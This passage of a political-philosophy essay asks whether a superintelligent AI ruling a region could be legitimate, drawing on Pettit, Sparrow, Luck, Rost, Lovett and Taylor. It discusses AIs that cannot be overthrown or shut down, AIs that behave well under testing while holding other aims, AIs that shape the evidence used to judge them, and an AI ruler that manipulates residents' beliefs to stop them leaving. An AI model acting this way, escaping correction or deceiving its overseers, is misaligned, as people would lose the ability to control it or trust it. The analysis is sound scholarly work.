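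Leslie Green compares groups with states in *Rights of Exit* (1998). Churches, universities and families impose rules that would be plainly unjust if a state imposed them, and members who complain may be told to "love it or leave it". Liberals don't accept that answer from a state. Green agrees with Kukathas that people may freely take large risks. He thinks the relevant question is whether leaving a group is so much less risky than leaving a country that members need no rights except the right to leave. Leaving a group may well be riskier than leaving a country for someone who would lose her marriage, her job and her God at once.

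Green also notes that in earlier work Kukathas imposed one further limit on groups, a ban on "cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment". Green cannot see what in Kukathas's argument supports the ban, which suggests that Kukathas did not always think the freedom to leave was enough.

Andrew Fagan argues in *The challenge of cultural diversity* (2018) that people become agents through their relationships, and that an oppressive relationship can harm a woman while also forming the core of her identity. To use a right of exit, she must be able to see herself as someone who makes choices, believe that she matters morally, and imagine living differently. If her culture has prevented this, free transport out would not help her much, and the fact that she stays does not show that she consents.

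Outsiders could use Fagan's argument to dismiss any choice they dislike. Kukathas wants to respect people as they are, and a contented Fatima might reasonably resent a philosopher who told her that she lacked a sense of her own worth. Baccarini and Perhat answer this well. They want every child to learn about other ways of life and acquire the skills to live one of them, and they would then accept whatever the adult chooses, including Fatima's life. The state need not judge whether any particular woman is autonomous. Under this approach, some strict communities will lose members and will have to put up with schooling that offends their consciences. That seems acceptable, because a parent's freedom of conscience does not include a right to decide what the child can consider when forming a conscience of their own.

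### Otsuka's islands

Michael Otsuka agrees with much of this criticism and still concludes that a deeply unequal society can be legitimate. Bertram (2004) discusses the relevant chapter of Otsuka's 2003 book in *Libertarianism without inequality (6)*, and Otsuka answers him in the comments. Otsuka imagines an enormous archipelago with more good islands than anyone needs and fast, cheap travel between them. Any group may settle an island as long as it leaves "enough and as good" for everyone else, a condition he takes from Locke. A person who dislikes every existing society can take an empty island and found a "monity", Otsuka's term for a state with one citizen.

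Suppose the owner of an island wants to recreate the court of Versailles. He invites people to enter a fair lottery that will make one of them the Duc d'Orléans and others peasants who must doff their caps to him. Otsuka thinks that if the entrants had good alternatives and knew what they were doing, the peasants have to accept the result and the society is legitimate. He says the same of a society of religious fundamentalists.

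Otsuka writes that "failure to leave" makes a highly illiberal government legitimate only under demanding conditions. People must choose from positions of equality, and even a theocracy must educate its children to make informed choices and to prosper elsewhere. Anyone who leaves must be fully compensated for what they lose, including friends and family.

Ana's ruler might be able to provide the island and the schooling, but full compensation is harder. Otsuka can stipulate it in a thought experiment, but nobody knows how much money would make up for seeing your mother once a year instead of every Sunday.

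Bertram objects that Otsuka would hold people to their choices for too long. On Otsuka's view, a young man who helps found a theocracy, agrees to a law against apostasy and later loses his faith could legitimately be punished. Bertram contrasts this with bankruptcy and divorce, which let people escape ruinous commitments. Otsuka replies that bankruptcy and divorce laws are justified because they protect the poor and powerless in an unequal world, and that among equals a fully informed adult could bind himself permanently. He would set a very high standard for such consent, one that teenagers in love would probably fail to meet. When a reader asked how anyone could apply the standard, Otsuka joked that perhaps we would "invent a machine to measure people against the standard".

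Bertram has the stronger argument. Rich and secure people also misjudge what they will want in thirty years, and equality would not prevent this. Otsuka's position would also let people freely enter a society that they are then forbidden to leave, which is an odd result for a theory built on free movement. Nozick accepted something similar when he wrote that a free system would let a person sell himself into slavery. If Otsuka and Nozick are right, a superintelligence could hold a referendum on permanent membership, forbid everyone who voted yes from leaving, and still claim that they had freely chosen its rule.

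### Who keeps the doors open?

In all these theories, somebody has to stop an island from locking people in. Nozick gives this job to a central authority, which also prevents communities from invading one another and settles disputes they cannot settle peacefully. He saw that enforcing the right to leave would raise hard questions:

- May a community hold on to a doctor it trained, if she promised to practise there?
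- What happens to the family obligations of someone who moves away?
- How much property may a person take?
- Can someone leave to escape punishment for a crime?
- How will children find out about other communities if their parents don't want them to know?

An authority that answers these questions makes law about education, families, property and crime for everyone in the archipelago. The guarantor is therefore a government, and people who move between islands remain under it. Bader argues, in Nozick's terms, that people can choose their association but not the "meta-association" that contains all the others, and that any meta-association imposes its ideals on those who would have preferred a different one.

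Nozick identifies the guarantor with the minimal state, which does little more than protect people from force, theft and fraud. He argues in part I of the book that such a state could arise without violating anyone's rights, and he does not claim that people consent to it by staying. On how to control an authority strong enough to act as guarantor, he writes that he has "nothing special to add to the standard literature" on federations and on checks and balances.

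Kukathas would rather keep the guarantor weak. *Two Constructions of Libertarianism* (2009) describes two possible societies. In a Union of Liberty, communities must meet strict standards of voluntariness because children will be born into them. In a Federation of Liberty, communities don't have to meet these standards and have much more freedom to run their own affairs. Kukathas prefers the Federation because he fears the Union could turn into rule by a strong authority with little respect for moral traditions that differ from its own. His fear is reasonable, but a weak guarantor could do little for Meliha.

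J. C. Lester, a libertarian critic of Kukathas, disputes that a monopoly legal system is inevitable. If several agencies could enforce the right to leave, people might be able to change the agency that protects this right as well as the island they live on. But if two agencies disagreed about whether a fifteen-year-old girl may leave home, the stronger one would decide unless both accepted some further authority.

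Otsuka holds that a government is legitimate only if the people under it have freely consented to it, and that outside governments have no right to interfere with a voluntary arrangement. Baccarini and Perhat ask who may then intervene when a theocracy stops teaching its children about the outside world. Its leaders have a strong reason to stop, because children who learn about other places may move to them. If nobody may intervene, the conditions meant to make the theocracy legitimate will not last. If a central power may intervene, Otsuka's archipelago starts to look like an ordinary liberal state that tolerates great variety, and by his own standard that power would seem to need everyone's consent.

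Baccarini and Perhat choose the liberal state. They base its authority on its constitutional protection of basic rights and opportunities, not on anyone's freedom to leave. They concede that rulers can abuse such a state too, citing Hungary and Poland. But a constitutional state, unlike Ana's region, has mechanisms for resisting rulers who break its principles.

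## The republican objection: a kind master is still a master

Ana cannot resist her ruler, though in twenty years of good government she has hardly needed to. Republicans think she is unfree even so, because she can live as she likes only as long as the AI is willing to let her.

The idea that a kind master is still a master goes back to ancient Rome, and Philip Pettit has done more than anyone to revive it. The objection applies even when people have consented to their ruler. The settler who read the AI's laws before choosing to live under them still has a master, even though she agreed to have one.

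### The slave of a kindly master

In his book *Republicanism*, Pettit (1997) defined domination by three conditions. One party dominates another to the extent that:

- it has the capacity to interfere with the other;
- it can do so on an arbitrary basis;
- the interference would affect choices that are otherwise open to the other.

Interference covers more than force. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) describes three ways to interfere with a choice: removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, and misrepresenting it. The AI removes an option when it floods Ana's orchard. It would replace one if it fined her for watering her trees, and misrepresent one if it falsely told her that her soil was poisoned.

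Pettit used "arbitrary" in this definition to mean that the choice is up to the decider alone, and that nothing forces the decider to respect other people's interests as those people see them. The word usually means random or unreasonable, and the AI's decision about the reservoir was neither. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018), he now prefers the term "uncontrolled" power, which is harder to misread.

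Pettit is most concerned with the basic liberties, such as speaking, worshipping, moving house, owning property and changing jobs. A person has the status of a free citizen when she is as secure in these as everyone else.

Roman writers illustrated domination with the slave of a kind master. The slave may go where he pleases and never be beaten, but he still depends on his master's mood. Saenz (2008) explains in the article *Republicanism* that Pettit treats domination and interference as different evils, either of which can occur without the other. Pettit's modern examples include a considerate husband in a country where the law gives husbands power over their wives, and an indulgent employer who can fire anyone at will.

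Isaiah Berlin, whose theory of freedom Pettit hopes to improve on, compared options to doors. A person is free if all the doors are open, including those she doesn't want to go through. Berlin counted the unwanted doors because otherwise a prisoner could free himself by learning to like prison. Pettit accepts this and adds that a doorkeeper who can shut the doors whenever he wants is in charge even if he never shuts one. Liking the AI and doing what he wants every day therefore doesn't make Ana's husband free.

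Critics reply that such power is everywhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy collects their examples, which include a gentle giant who could flatten his neighbours and a nurse who could infect a wound instead of cleaning it. Any group of people might also gang up on somebody. If all this counts as domination, there seems little point in objecting to it.

Pettit replies to the point about gangs that, although it is possible *that* the customers in a café might band together against you, it is not yet possible *for* them to do so if none of them expects the others to join in. A café full of racists who know they would back one another does dominate a black customer. The law can also make interference so risky for the giant and the nurse that other people need not fear it. These replies may not resolve every awkward case for the theory, but they don't clear Ana's ruler of domination,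 because it already has the power to act and no police force to deter it.

### Why laws need not make people unfree

Pettit objects only to interference that the people subject to it do not control, so a law they control together can restrict them without dominating them. A republican who objected to all interference would have to be an anarchist, because every state interferes with its people by taxing them, fining them and imprisoning some of them.

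Pettit looks for this control in three kinds of institution. The rule of law, entrenched rights and the separation of powers weaken a government enough for people to resist it. Elections let people choose who holds office. Contestation lets people challenge a decision and get it changed. This requires independent courts, a free press, reliable public information and a right to protest.

Suppose an elected government wanted Ana's valley. She could demand the engineers' report, take the ministry to court, give interviews and campaign against the minister. If she still lost, Pettit's test is that she has no legitimate complaint if she has good reason to see the outcome as just tough luck. She has good reason if the decision came from a system that she and everyone else control equally, because such a system would sometimes go against her even if nobody in power was hostile or indifferent to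 her.

Ana also has good evidence that the AI bears her no ill will, because it has treated her well for twenty years. But that is evidence about the AI's character, and its good will is all she has to rely on. In the democracy, she could rely on the system even if the minister disliked her. Under the AI, she fails Pettit's test because she has no share in controlling the decision.

The encyclopedia describes warehouses where algorithms already set workloads and cut the hours of workers who fall behind, and the workers typically can't contest the result. They can at least complain about the algorithm to a company, a union or a court, while Ana has no authority above the AI to complain to.

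### Sparrow: the pets of kind owners

In 1970 the computer scientist Marvin Minsky predicted that if computers took control, "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, uses Pettit's theory to argue that this would be a disaster even if the machines were devoted to us. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are free only if nobody has an uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices.
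2. The governed control a government only if they can stop it when its reasons fail to convince them, and their ultimate check is the capacity to overthrow it.
3. A superintelligence could defeat any human attempt to limit its power.
4. So people could not control a superintelligence, however friendly it was.
5. So they would be unfree.

Sparrow concludes that anyone who thinks research might produce a superintelligence has strong reason to stop that research. He does not claim to know whether the research will produce one. He takes premise 3 from writers who worry about superintelligence, such as Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and calls it "an article of faith" among them.

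Pettit also holds that citizens with general support ought to be able to overthrow a corrupted constitution, ideally by peaceful means. Premise 2 therefore matters even in a settled democracy, where it may sound melodramatic because citizens rarely think about overthrowing anyone. A human ruler is vulnerable because he needs people to collect his taxes and guard his palace, and his guards can change sides. Some dictators still die in office because these people fail to act together. The AI doesn't depend on people in this way, so Ana's neighbours could all go on strike without shutting down any of its power stations.

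Sparrow thinks a friendly AI that consulted people and carried out their wishes might be a useful tool, but people would still depend on its willingness to listen. A harder case for him is an AI whose makers had guaranteed that it would never *want* to harm anyone. He replies that it would still dominate people, because it could harm them if it wanted to, but he allows that people might keep their freedom if its design made such a desire impossible. He doubts that anyone could build this, and he worries that a machine with fixed motives might hold forever to a mistaken idea of what people need.

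Pettit makes a similar distinction. According to the encyclopedia, he holds that an inner restraint reduces domination only if it disables the powerful party, as a deep-seated neurosis might, which ordinary kindness does not do. Even a disabling restraint would give Ana only part of what she lacks, because a machine that could not wish her harm could still flood her orchard without giving her any say if it thought this was for her own good.

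Sparrow also applies Pettit's eyeball test. People pass it if they can look one another in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to another's power. "AI is unlikely to have eyeballs," Sparrow writes, and staring into its cameras would not reassure anyone that it saw them as equals. He expects people to pander to it, as dogs and cats try to please whoever feeds them.

The eyeball test is the wrong test for a government, because Pettit designed it for relations between citizens, such as spouses, or workers and employers. The AI's region might do better on it than any democracy, since a superintelligent police force and welfare office could protect every wife from her husband and every tenant from her landlord. The test that applies to a ruler is the tough-luck test, and the AI fails it.

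### Luck: would a good God make us unfree?

In *Freedom, AI and God* (2024), Morgan Luck thinks Sparrow's argument proves too much. Luck replaces the friendly AI with God and keeps the other premises. The argument then implies that we should not want God to exist, because we should want to be free and so should not want anything to dominate us. Many people, including some atheists, think it would be good if God existed, and they are mistaken if Sparrow is right.

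Luck uses a philosopher's idea of God, taken from Richard Swinburne, as an agent who can do anything, knows everything and is perfectly free. Swinburne argues that such an agent would have to be good, since it would know the best action and nothing would distract it from taking it. Luck then checks whether any of Sparrow's points applies to the AI but not to God:

- Benevolence does not stop an AI from dominating, so it would not stop God.
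- People could not overthrow God either, however carefully he consulted them.
- God cannot have evil desires, yet few people deny that he would be an agent, so a machine with fixed good desires might be an agent too.
- Nobody could look God in the eye as an equal.

Luck finds no relevant difference and questions whether people should want to be completely free. He asks readers to compare two futures. In both, a friendly AI helps humanity grow rich, but humanity becomes decadent and fearful and decides to attack every alien civilisation that might become a rival. In one future, the AI cannot act against human interests, and humans destroy or enslave all other intelligent life. In the other, the AI can act against human interests, and it stops the attack. Luck thinks the second future is plainly better, even though its AI dominates people.

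Luck concludes that people should want to be optimally rather than maximally free. An agent that optimised their freedom would give them as much freedom as possible while keeping the power to interfere when that was right. It would let a parent scold a child slightly too harshly, because preventing this wouldn't be worth the intrusion, but it would stop a parent from burning a child with a cigarette. Luck draws on Anca Gheaus, who argues that parents should have some unchecked power over their children, because removing all of it would deprive children of the care and intimacy they need. She adds that society should choose the least dominating way of raising children that it can.

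The example of the aliens shows that preventing domination is not always the most important thing. Sparrow need not deny this. He accepts that there might be circumstances in which people should agree to become an AI's pets, though he would still call the prospect a "threat rather than promise". Similarly, a patient can be right to agree to an amputation even though losing a leg is bad. Luck goes further and says that if a friendly AI turned out to be bad for us, it would not be because we had lost our freedom to the right kind of agent. His examples don't establish that, because they show only that something else can matter more than preventing domination.

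They also justify much less power than Ana's ruler has. Luck's AI steps in to prevent the destruction of whole civilisations. An AI that wanted people to be as free as possible would presumably let them manage their own reservoirs, hospital budgets and school timetables, and interfere only to prevent atrocities. By Luck's standard, a superintelligence that runs a region needs to explain why it doesn't do less.

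The comparison with God is weakest on goodness. Swinburne's God is good by nature, so anyone who hopes he exists is hoping for something good. The makers of an AI have to infer its goodness from its behavior, and a system with other aims might behave just as well during testing. People who put a superintelligence in charge may therefore get a bad ruler they cannot remove. Even someone who doesn't value freedom in itself has that reason to keep control over a ruler.

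Parents are a poor comparison for the same reason. Courts can remove a child from a cruel parent, and children grow up. The residents of Ana's region are already adults, and no court could remove them from the AI's rule.

Luck says the real question is whether a friendly superintelligence would be the right kind of agent to dominate us, and admits, "I do not feel particularly confident that it would be". He therefore defends a ruler that people could know to be good, but doesn't say what they should do about one they merely believe to be good, which is the only kind anybody could build. A good dominator might be welcome, but its existence wouldn't show that it had a right to anyone's obedience.

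### Raz: authority as a service

Raz's theory might supply that right without requiring consent or popular control. He models authority on an arbitrator. Two people ask her to settle a dispute, and she considers the reasons that already apply to them, such as what each promised and paid. Her ruling then replaces those reasons, so the loser cannot go back to them and decide that he was right after all. A ruler's directives can replace people's own judgement in the same way.

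This argument is better than one that relies only on the AI's intelligence. The philosopher David Estlund calls the mistake in that second argument the "expert/boss fallacy", because knowing more than other people does not make anyone their boss. Raz requires more than knowledge, since the directives must help Ana more than her own judgment would to do what she already has reason to do, such as keep her family safe and avoid wasting her neighbours' water.

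Raz thought that human governments usually have less authority than they claim, and that how much they have varies from person to person. A villager who has lived beside a river all his life may know more about protecting it than the officials do, in which case they have no authority over him on that matter. Ana probably doesn't have this exemption, because the AI has measured every spring in her valley and modelled the next century of rainfall. A superintelligence would remove nearly all the exceptions that depend on someone knowing better. That leaves Raz's exception for matters that people should decide for themselves, and Ana could argue that whether her family keeps its home is one of them.

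An AI could pass Raz's test with its borders closed. The closure could still be wrong under Raz's theory, because where to live may be another thing people should decide for themselves. But opening the border would give the AI no new authority over the reservoir. On this account, the free car is decent to provide but has almost no bearing on the right to rule.

It is hard to know whether the AI passes this test. Rost (2026), in *Evaluating Bounded Superintelligent Authority in Multi-Level Governance*, considers Raz's theory the most promising route to legitimate rule by an AI, but reads it as requiring that people can judge the ruler's record for themselves. A superintelligence changes so much that nobody can easily tell how things would have gone without it, and it can anticipate and shape the statistics that people use to judge it. Free neighbouring countries would help a little, since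 Ana could compare her region with places the AI does not run, but only if she could trust what she heard about them.

### What if the AI's powers were limited?

Rost also asks wha superintelligence with only a limited job could rule legitimately. He imagines an AI that handles one area, such as checking compliance with treaties, while human institutions control everything else. Those institutions could suspend or dissolve the AI and would have to renew its mandate from time to time. He assumes that the AI sincerely tries to do its job. Ana's ruler would not fit this case, because nobody can suspend it.

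He sets six requirements and illustrates each with an existing institution, most of them unelected.

| Requirement | Existing institution | Limited superintelligence |
|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: it has a defensible claim to authority, and citizens can assess its reasons | A sentencing algorithm in Wisconsin partly failed, because its maker kept the method secret | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Accountability: it must explain itself and face consequences | Central banks largely pass, because legislators can judge their results and replace their leaders | Fails for now, though technical progress might help |
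| Corrigibility: people can correct it or shut it down | Roman dictators accepted short terms, but emergency powers have tended to spread | Unsolved, though technical progress might help |
| Non-domination: people can effectively contest what it does | The European Commission faces many formal checks but weak political opposition | Fails, and needs new theory |
| Subsidiarity: it acts only where lower levels of government cannot | National parliaments can object to European Union proposals but cannot block them | Fails, though better design might help |
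| Resilience: everything else still works if it breaks down | Financial regulation gained new layers after 2008 but little power of enforcement | Fails, though better design might help |

Four of these failures are structural, meaning they follow from the gap in ability and would persist however people built the system. Rost thinks two of them are tractable. Several AIs checking one another would reduce the danger of depending on a single machine, and independent judges could enforce written limits on what each may do. But the limits would come under constant pressure. Legislatures that saw an AI do its first job well would offer it others, and in an emergency people would want it to exceed its powers and would probably forgive it afterwards.

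He thinks legitimacy and non-domination are harder because existing theories assume that rulers and ruled have comparable minds. A diligent reader can follow a judge's 200-page opinion. If an AI's reasoning is merely hidden, engineers may find a way to reveal it, but if no human could follow it, publishing it would not help. The same gap in understanding weakens several safeguards. The governor of a central bank that explains itself badly can still be removed, but legislators who can't understand an AI's work will struggle to question it, punish it or know when to shut it down.

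One might object that Rost took his requirements from democratic theory, so an undemocratic ruler was bound to fail them. He replies that a rigged test would have failed every existing institution too, whereas his results were mixed. But he tested each institution on only one requirement. He also says that a proposal is inadequate if it fails any one of the six requirements, but admits that real institutions do not satisfy all six perfectly. By that rule, many human authorities are inadequate too. He is more convincing when he argues that people know how to repair a central bank but do not yet know how to contest a mind that outperforms them at everything.

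Having several AIs would not solve that problem for Ana. A slave with three masters who watch one another is safer than a slave with one, but he is still a slave. Binding rules might do more. In work that the encyclopedia discusses, the republican Frank Lovett argues that public and reliably enforced rules reduce domination even if the people under them had no part in writing them. Rost likewise suggests that a more permissive theory might accept constraints that prevented arbitrary interference however capable the AI was. If engineers could build an AI that could take land only under a published code, Lovett could say that Ana was less dominated. Pettit would reply that she still had no share in deciding the code's rules. Nobody has yet shown how to make such a constraint hold against a superintelligence.

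### Is the problem power or rank?

The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks republicans have misunderstood what is wrong with having a master. In his view, the deepest complaint is about subordination, or ranking beneath another person. Pettit's *Domination and Subordination* (2026), a paper for a colloquium at New York University, explains how the two ideas differ.

Subordination includes being under another person's power, as well as having less influence over third parties or receiving less respect for no good reason. But it requires that people notice the inequality and respond to it, whereas a person can be dominated without knowing it. Pettit illustrates the difference with Nora and Torvald, the married couple in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. If subordination were Nora's only problem, it would be enough for Torvald to be full of good will and regret the power the law gives him, but ending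 domination would require changing the law.

Kolodny also holds that only human beings can subordinate one another. A state cannot be anyone's superior, but the officials behind it can, since the state is, "when the robes and badges are stripped away, other people". Ana's ruler has no people behind it, so on a strict reading of Kolodny's view, a superintelligence might subordinate nobody, and its two million subjects would all be equals in having no power at all. Someone who shared his view could reasonably prefer the AI to a human king, unless a company or a small group gave the AI its orders.

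This would probably not comfort Ana much. She wants to keep her orchard, and it makes little difference to her whether the ruler that can take it outranks her or is the kind of thing that has no rank. Her complaint is about the ruler's power, so Pettit seems to describe it better.

The two philosophers also treat leaving differently. Kolodny counts an inequality as less objectionable if people can readily escape it. Pettit distinguishes three powers through which a state can dominate its people, and a right to leave limits only the first of them:

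- Corralling power lets a state force people to live under it or stop them from going.
- Discriminatory power lets it treat similar people differently, for instance by flooding Ana's valley instead of the next one because she complains too much.
- Discretionary power lets it choose whatever laws it likes, provided they apply to everyone.

Pettit does not blame any state for the fact that everyone has to live under some state, because no one arranged the world that way. He makes an exception for invaders, and an AI that took charge of a region where two million people already lived would look rather like an invader. He also expects citizens to uphold the right to leave, through a constitution that the government cannot change on its own. In Ana's region only the AI upholds that right, so it keeps even the power to stop people from leaving.

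## Can the power to leave end domination?

If someone other than the AI upheld Ana's right to leave, and she would lose nothing by leaving, some republicans would say that she no longer had a master. A hotel manager can close the pool or double the price of a room without consulting his guests, but a guest who can move to an equally good hotel across the street is not in his power.

Lovett, in *A General Theory of Domination and Justice* (2010), builds this idea into the definition of domination. On his account, one party dominates another when their relationship has three features:

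- Dependency: the weaker party could leave only at a high cost.
- Unequal power: the stronger party can do more to the weaker than the weaker can do in return.
- Arbitrariness: no effective rules constrain how the stronger party uses its power.

Dependency comes in degrees, and Lovett measures it by the exit cost, or how much a person would lose by leaving. A slave whose master will kill her if she runs is about as dependent as anyone can be. A bookkeeper who could resign on Friday and start an equally good job on Monday is hardly dependent. If a person lost nothing by leaving, she would not be dependent and therefore would not be dominated, however powerful the other party was.

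Pettit relies mainly on voice, but he writes in a note that people who could set an arrangement aside at will would have "a certain sort of control" over it, even if they had no other say (quoted in Taylor 2017, *Exit Left*).

Ana's free car does not achieve this, because the AI could cancel it at any time. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Lovett denies that self-restraint by the powerful even reduces domination, and an AI that makes leaving easy out of kindness is only restraining itself. To find out how dependent Ana is, one would have to ask how hard it would be for her to leave if the AI wanted her to stay.

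### How far can treatment fall before people go?

Some simple arithmetic shows how much protection an exit gives. A person leaves when

value of life inside < outside option − exit cost.

Suppose Ana's present life is worth 100 points to her, life across the border would be worth 70, and she would lose 30 by moving. She will leave only if her present life falls below 40, so the AI can take away 60 points before she goes. If moving involved no loss, she would leave at anything below 70, and the AI could still take away 30.

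Those last 30 points exist because the AI governs better than its neighbours, so help with moving would not remove them. If the AI doubled the value of Ana's life to 200 while the neighbours did not improve, it could take 130 points from her before she left, even if moving were free. An open border therefore restrains a ruler least when the ruler is far better than the alternatives, which is what people hope a superintelligence would be.

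The AI may also be able to change the other numbers:

| Change | Outside option | Exit cost | Ana leaves below |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70 | 30 | 40 |
| The AI finds her a new orchard and pays for the move | 70 | 10 | 60 |
| The AI persuades the neighbours to turn apple growers away from their best land | 50 | 30 | 20 |
| The AI taxes whatever emigrants take with them | 70 | 50 | 20 |
| The AI convinces her that life outside is worth only 45 | 70 (she believes 45) | 30 | 15 |

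By Pettit's test, taxing emigrants is interference even though the border stays open. Offering Ana a bonus to stay is not interference if she can refuse it, because she keeps every option she had before.

Changing what Ana believes is the hardest of these moves to detect, because the law, the border and the price of the journey all stay the same. An outside inspector who checked only whether the border was open would find nothing wrong. But whenever her life inside is worth between 15 and 40, Ana would be better off leaving and doesn't know it.

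Exit costs also vary from person to person. Suppose a young engineer's exit cost is 5 and Ana's is 60, because of her mother and son. The engineer would leave if life under the ruler fell to 65, and Ana only if it fell to 10. If the ruler wanted to keep both and had to treat them alike, it would need to keep life above 65 for everyone, so the engineer's mobility would protect Ana too. A ruler that could treat each resident differently might give the engineer just over 65 and Ana just over 10. Few human governments know their subjects well enough to do this, but a superintelligence might know the point at which every resident would leave. Ana would then need a rule of equal treatment that the AI could not break, and a right to leave doesn't supply one.

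The arithmetic holds only if people have time to leave. They have time when a school gets a little worse every year, but not when they are arrested overnight.

### When leaving pays only in company

Some people would gain by leaving only if others came with them. Imagine a congregation of 500 in Ana's valley whose members speak a dialect that nobody else understands. Life in the region has fallen to 45 for each of them, and moving would mean a loss of 30 for each. A member who leaves alone can expect a life worth 40, with nobody to talk to or pray with. That figure rises by 10 for every hundred members who go too.

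If she left alone, she would end up with 40 − 30 = 10, so she stays. If all 500 left, each would have about 90 − 30 = 60. With 350 companions, she would have 40 + 35 − 30 = 45, the same as if she stayed. She will therefore leave only if she expects more than 350 others to leave, and the others reason the same way. If they all expect the rest to stay, the whole congregation stays, even though every member would be better off if they all left.

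The AI could push these people down to 10 points before any of them would leave alone, but they would leave together at anything below 60. So the ability to organise is worth 50 points to each of them, more than a free removal van would be. A ruler could keep them from leaving by making it hard for them to learn one another's intentions, while truthfully announcing that any individual may leave at any time.

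According to the encyclopedia, Lovett's later work uses the term "latent team" for a group that has solved such coordination problems or is about to. The congregation could become one by keeping a list on which each member promises to leave if 350 others do. Nobody would leave until enough members had signed. A superintelligence could run the scheme quickly, but it would then know everyone who wanted to go, so the members would be wiser to give the list to someone else.

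### Taylor's market in governments

Robert Taylor has made the fullest republican case for exit. He starts from one of Pettit's examples, in which you give a friend the key to your alcohol cupboard and tell him to return it only after a day's notice. If you ask for it at midnight and he refuses, he interferes with you but doesn't dominate you, because he is following your instructions. Taylor then imagines a market of key-keepers. If one were careless or bossy, you could move to another, and the fear of losing you would deter them all from behaving that way, so you would hardly need to give instructions. Adam Smith had made a similar point about the tradesman with a thousand customers, who is a little obliged to all of them but not absolutely dependent on any one.

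Taylor applies this to marriages, jobs and governments. He argues that exit restrains power only if the law allows it, people can afford it, and the abuser loses something when they leave. He would therefore spend public money on relocation vouchers, retraining and a basic income. He criticises Nozick and Kukathas for offering a right to leave that is "entirely formal", since someone may have it without the means to use it.

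For governments, he borrows the economist Charles Tiebout's 1956 model, in which many towns offer different mixes of services and taxes, and fully informed residents move between them at no cost. A town that bullies or overcharges its residents loses them and their taxes. In the arithmetic above, a rival town would offer Ana 99 with an exit cost of 0, so her own town could take only one point before she left.

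Taylor argues that such a market would meet Pettit's own standards for popular control. Each resident would personally control which government she lived under. That control would not depend on any mayor's goodwill, since a town that ignored its residents would go broke. If no town suited her perfectly, that would be tough luck rather than the work of a hostile will.

Pettit rejected this route because he thought a general right of veto or exit would leave the state "at the mercy of individual whim". Taylor answers that federations let people move freely between cities and provinces without law collapsing. Taylor is right about moving, because a city can still govern the people who stay. But a veto would let one person block a law for everyone.

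But Taylor concedes that his model loses most of its force at the national level, because emigration is too difficult for anyone except the wealthy and multinational companies. He also says that a national government has to create the market, by paying for the vouchers and making each town live on its own revenue, and that voters have to control that government. Ana's ruler is itself the highest authority, and nobody can remove it. If it paid for relocation, it would also decide who qualified and how much they got. Taylor admits that officials can abuse this kind of discretion even in a democracy.

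Democracy is supposed to include people in the decisions that affect them, and theorists usually take this to mean membership and a voice. In *Voting with Your Feet*, Warren (2011) argues that rights and capacities for exit can also empower people effectively and with little effort, "particularly for those without voice". Ana seems to fit that description, but by Taylor's account Warren is thinking of political parties and civil-society organisations, and is highly sceptical that moving away can reduce domination by a state. So neither writer claims that freedom to leave would end domination by a ruler like Ana's, which is what a defender of that ruler would need to show.

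### What would a superintelligence lose?

Taylor's towns behave well because they need residents. Clark, Golder and Golder (2017), in *An Exit, Voice and Loyalty Model of Politics*, show how much a government's behavior depends on that kind of need. In their game, a government has taken something worth 1 from a citizen. She can accept the loss, leave, or protest, which reduces her payoff by some amount. If she protests, the government either returns what it took or ignores her. If it ignores her, she decides again whether to leave.

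Let L be the value to the government of keeping her. If she would never leave, it can ignore her and have both the thing and the citizen, worth 1 + L. If she would leave, it must choose between giving the thing back and keeping her, which is worth L, and keeping the thing and losing her, which is worth 1. It therefore gives way only when two conditions hold:

- She would be better off leaving than accepting the loss.
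- L is greater than 1, so that losing her would hurt the government more than giving way.

Clark and colleagues call a government "autonomous" towards a citizen if L is 1 or less. Such a government ignores her no matter how good her outside option is.

When both conditions hold and the government can foresee what she will do, it doesn't take the thing in the first place. The people with the most power over a government may therefore never need to complain. Clark and colleagues mention the Wallenbergs, a Swedish business family reported in the late 1990s to control 40 per cent of the country's stock market, whose motto means "To be, not to be seen".

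That example should worry a republican, because the power to leave gives the most influence to the people the ruler most needs to keep. Pettit wants citizens to share control equally. A government that fears departures will listen to a bank owner before an orchard owner, even if the orchard owner has the better complaint.

Taylor notes that even a human government can stop needing its people. A town funded by grants from the capital has no financial reason to care who moves away, a problem he compares to the "resource curse" of states that depend on oil or minerals. An AI that needs no taxpayers, workers or soldiers would be an extreme case. If it values the valley at 1 and Ana's presence at close to 0, it will ignore her threat to leave, because if she goes it keeps the valley and has one fewer objector.

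The power to leave can protect people by letting them get away from a ruler they dislike. It can also discipline the ruler, if the ruler behaves better in order to keep them. If a superintelligence loses nothing when people leave, the power to leave can still protect those who go, but it gives the superintelligence no reason to govern better. The people who stay, mostly those who found it hardest to leave, would be no better governed than before.

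A *benevolent* AI might lose something, however, because it cares how people fare. It could learn from a wave of departures that it had made a mistake. Clark and colleagues point out that Hirschman imagined organisations in roughly this position, where decline is an accident that the managers would gladly repair if they knew about it. In Clark and colleagues' own model, the government chose to take something. Hirschman's version fits Ana's ruler better. If thousands of families left after a change to the schools, the AI would have good evidence of a problem with the schools and would want to fix it.

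This is an advantage of an open border, and it might make the AI's government better. But Ana would depend just as much on the AI's good will, because departures would influence the AI only through that good will. Even an AI that cared about her might not mind her leaving. If it thought she would be happier across the border, it could let her go and flood the valley.

People might be able to give the AI something to lose when residents leave. Taylor suggests that a central government could imitate the pressure of departures by tying each town's grant to its population. Neighbouring countries might likewise supply the AI with computer chips in proportion to the number of people who chose to live under it. But this would work only if the neighbours could cut off the supply and the AI could not make its own chips. Outsiders would then have power over the AI, so it would no longer be an unaccountable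 ruler.

The scheme would also give the AI a reason to stop people from leaving. East Germany's government built the Berlin Wall in 1961 because, according to Clark and colleagues, it had realized that it depended on its citizens to keep the economy afloat. An AI that needed residents could use subtler means, such as making it harder to leave or making life elsewhere worse. But a ruler that loses nothing when people leave has no selfish reason to listen to them. Exit can therefore discipline a ruler only if the ruler needs its people and someone else can protect their ability to leave.

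### Does leaving weaken complaint or strengthen it?

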